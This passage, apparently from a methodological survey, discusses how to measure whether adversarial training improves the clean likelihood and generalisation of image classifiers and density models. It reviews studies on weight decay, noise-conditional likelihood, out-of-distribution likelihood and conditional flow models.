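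Separate tuning matters because ordinary and adversarial training may need different settings. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) notes that adversarial training is more sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, training time, weight decay and early stopping. The attack also changes the course of training, since each update depends on it as well as on the example. Using the same settings for both could hide a real gain from adversarial training if they were tuned for ordinary training, or produce a false gain if they were tuned for adversarial training.

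The kernel experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues show why the comparison needs a good baseline. Adversarial training roughly matched cross-validated ridge regression across a range of training-set sizes. On the benchmark datasets, ridge regression was tuned over 20 combinations of kernel width and penalty, while adversarial training had a fixed radius and was tuned over only five kernel widths. If they had fixed the ridge penalty at a poor value, adversarial training would have seemed to improve the fit.

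Choosing the radius on validation data also exaggerates its benefit there. Suppose none of ten radii has any real effect, and each measured NLL has an independent error of 0.01 nats. The best of the ten will still look about 0.015 nats better than ordinary training on average, so the gain has to be measured on test data that played no part in the choice. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) compares several radii on clean validation recordings and chooses ε = 0.1, which consistently beat ordinary training for two network designs. The score is a ranking measure, not a likelihood, and the paper is about recordings that differ from the training data, so the gain may come from robustness to that difference and not from lower estimation error.

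Detecting small gains also requires paired runs, in which an ordinary and an adversarially trained network share a training subset, starting weights and order of examples. If the held-out NLL has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats across runs, and paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two networks has a standard deviation of 0.013 nats, compared with 0.028 for unrelated runs. A true gain of 0.01 nats would then be three times its standard error with about 14 pairs, compared with 72 runs of each kind without pairing.

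The final attacks show whether the network that gained clean likelihood is also robust. Adversarial training with a radius of 1/4 of a pixel level might improve the clean fit but leave the network vulnerable to attacks at 8/255. Such training would be a useful regulariser, but it wouldn't show that defending a model improves its clean fit.

### Weight decay against adversarial training

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, made the most direct comparison with an ordinary regulariser. They begin with the margin shift in logistic regression, restated in terms of distance. Let d(x) be the distance from an input x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. For an attacker with a Euclidean radius ε, the margin under attack is

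$$\|w\|\,\big(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Adversarial training moves every example a distance ε towards the wrong side. With ε = 0.25, an example 0.1 inside the correct region ends up 0.15 inside the wrong one. Weight decay leaves the examples where they are and shrinks ‖w‖, which makes the loss change more gradually across the boundary. If ε exceeds every example's distance from the boundary, the model misclassifies the whole perturbed training set, and training can fail. Strong weight decay makes the model underfit but doesn't cause this instability.

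They tested the idea on telling handwritten threes from sevens, with an FGSM attack at ε = 0.25 of the pixel range:

| Training method | Clean error (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6 | 99 |
| Euclidean weight decay, starting from class averages | 4 | 59 |
| Euclidean weight decay, random start | about 4 | 64 |
| ℓ1 weight decay, random start | about 4 | 43 |
| FGSM adversarial training | about 4 | 29 |

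The adversarially trained model did best against the attack it was trained on. But a different attack, which set about 20 well-chosen pixels to white, reduced its accuracy to chance, while the model with Euclidean weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder method and that adversarial training works only within a limited range of radii.

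On clean data, every defended model had more than twice the error of the ordinary model. This isn't surprising, because a model with 785 parameters and about 12,000 training images has little overfitting to remove. The experiment therefore shows the effect of too much regularisation, but not which method would regularise better in a small sample or at a small radius. Galloway and colleagues also report error rates rather than likelihoods.

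Goodfellow and colleagues had reported, from an earlier control experiment, that a penalty on the weights couldn't reproduce the benefit of adversarial training on MNIST. Galloway and colleagues also criticise this control, because the only figure reported came from a single trial in which the penalty left the network with 5% error on its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues did say that weaker penalties let the network train but brought no regularising benefit. They gave no error rates for those penalties, so it is hard to judge how well they had tuned the control.

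The CIFAR-10 comparison is harder to interpret. It sets a four-layer network with weight decay against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained wide ResNet, which has about 250 times as many parameters. The small network was more accurate when the attack radius exceeded 40/255. With 26% of pixel values randomly swapped, it was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for the large one. But the small network was also trained adversarially, and with label smoothing, so weight decay is only one of several differences between the two. In a closer comparison, the same small network without weight decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate under PGD attacks with radii below 16/255. Weight decay therefore seems to help adversarial training, but the experiment doesn't show that weight decay can replace it.

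Weight decay also changes calibration. Galloway and colleagues note that in a network with l layers and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying all the weights by a constant c multiplies the logits by cˡ. Shrinking the weights of a four-layer network by 10% therefore shrinks its logits by about a third, exactly as temperature scaling could. The weight-decay model therefore needs temperature scaling too before its log loss is compared with that of another model.

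### Almost invisible noise and image likelihood

Even a well-designed experiment can mislead if the likelihood mostly measures details that people don't care about. Li and Kluger (2022) tested this in *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* by giving each colour value a probability π of moving up or down by one level out of 255. People can hardly see the change even at π = 1, when every value moves. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) in bits per dimension, which is an upper bound for VDM, ScoreFlow and VDVAE. NCPN is Li and Kluger's network, trained normally or with one of three schedules of random noise (VE, sub-VP and VP).

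| Model | CIFAR-10, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | ImageNet, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDM | 2.49 | 3.75 | 3.97 | 3.40 | 3.76 | 3.88 |
| Sparse Transformer | 2.80 | 3.82 | 3.98 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.89 |
| VDVAE | 2.84 | 3.90 | 4.10 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.82 |
| PixelSNAIL | 2.85 | 3.83 | 3.99 | – | – | – |
| ScoreFlow | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.99 | – | – | – |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | 3.84 | 4.01 | 3.52 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
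| DenseFlow | 2.98 | 3.80 | 4.02 | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| Flow++ | 3.09 | 3.86 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.82 | 3.99 |
| NCPN, ordinary | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 3.49 | 3.68 | 3.88 |
| NCPN, VE noise | 2.87 | 3.75 | 3.95 | 3.32 | 3.67 | 3.85 |
| NCPN, sub-VP noise | 2.95 | 3.69 | 3.94 | 3.36 | 3.66 | 3.82 |
| NCPN, VP noise | 3.20 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.43 | 3.63 | 3.79 |

The Sparse Transformer beats the older PixelCNN++ by 0.12 bits per dimension on clean CIFAR-10 images, but by only 0.02 with noise at π = 0.5. Li and Kluger infer that much of the recent progress lies in modelling the least significant bit of each colour value.

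They also treat the jump in NLL as a failure of the models, which is less convincing. The noise is random, so even a perfect model of the noisy images would generally need more bits. At π = 1, each value changes in one of two equally likely ways, which can add as much as 1 bit per dimension. The Sparse Transformer's NLL rises by 1.18, and much of that may be unavoidable. A good model of clean images should also give noisy ones a lower probability.

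A small loss of likelihood from adversarial training may be harmless. An attacker with a radius of 1/255 can scramble the last bit, so a robust density model can't rely on it. A loss of 0.1 bits per dimension could come entirely from this bit, even if the model represents shapes and colours as well as before, and a gain of the same size could be just as trivial. Researchers can check by retraining both models on images with the last bit removed and scoring them on such images as well.

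The NCPN results also show how hard it is to identify a cause from held-out scores alone. Li and Kluger describe noise training as a form of regularisation, and VE noise improved the clean score by 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.17 on ImageNet. But we would expect regularisation to help less on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many images. They also halved the dropout rate on CIFAR-10 because the noise already regularised the model, and they apparently used the lower rate for the ordinary network too, so that baseline may have had too little regularisation. Clean training scores would help to identify the cause, but the paper doesn't report them.

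### High likelihood for unrelated images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a GLOW model on CIFAR-10. It gave photographs of house numbers a better score (2.389 bits per dimension) than CIFAR-10 test images (3.464), although its training data contained no house numbers. The pattern held throughout training, so early stopping couldn't have prevented it. It also appeared in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel at a time.

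This happens partly because some images are easier to predict. A GLOW model trained on house numbers scored 2.057 on them, which was 0.33 better than the CIFAR-10 model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, add that the most probable points of a distribution can be very unlike its usual samples. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near the centre.

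Average likelihood is still a valid measure of fit to clean data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains that maximising the expected likelihood minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. But that holds only when the test data come from the true distribution. If the test set contains plainer images than the training set, its score will be better and the gap between training and test scores will look smaller. The experiment therefore has to test both models on the same images. A higher likelihood for a single image also doesn't show that the image is more natural.

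### Labels are a tiny part of an image's likelihood

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, studied flow models that assign a joint probability to an image and its label. They concluded that density modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds". With ten classes, a model that guesses the label uniformly needs only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, more than one that predicts it perfectly. Their models need more than 10,000 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image. Spread over the image's 3,072 dimensions, the label's 3.3 bits come to about 0.001 bits per dimension.

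Ordinary maximum likelihood training gave a poor classifier, with 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an image-modelling score of 3.47 bits per dimension. Giving the classification loss about 3,000 times more weight relative to the image term raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the score to 3.54. A different arrangement of the hidden variables did slightly better on both, with 84.0% and 3.53, so at least a little of the worsening was avoidable.

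The density also failed to separate the classes. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, and the model gave the blends a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real images. Every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed the threshold they used to detect unnatural images, whereas on MNIST every blend passed for only 0.5% of pairs. They then placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for blended images now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The failure therefore seems to come from the large amount of image detail unrelated to the class.

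They also construct a model that is arbitrarily close to the true distribution but that an attacker can fool on about half of its inputs. This proves that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that the two conflict, because the true distribution has the best possible likelihood and, in their construction, gives a classifier that resists the same attack.

An improvement of 0.01 bits per dimension in such a joint model is ten times the label's contribution, so it is almost useless as evidence about classification. A worsening is just as ambiguous, because Fetaya and colleagues' models got worse by 0.06 to 0.07 bits per dimension from the emphasis on classification alone, without any adversarial training. To measure the effect of adversarial training, researchers would have to compare the adversarially trained model with one trained with the same classification loss but no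 attack.
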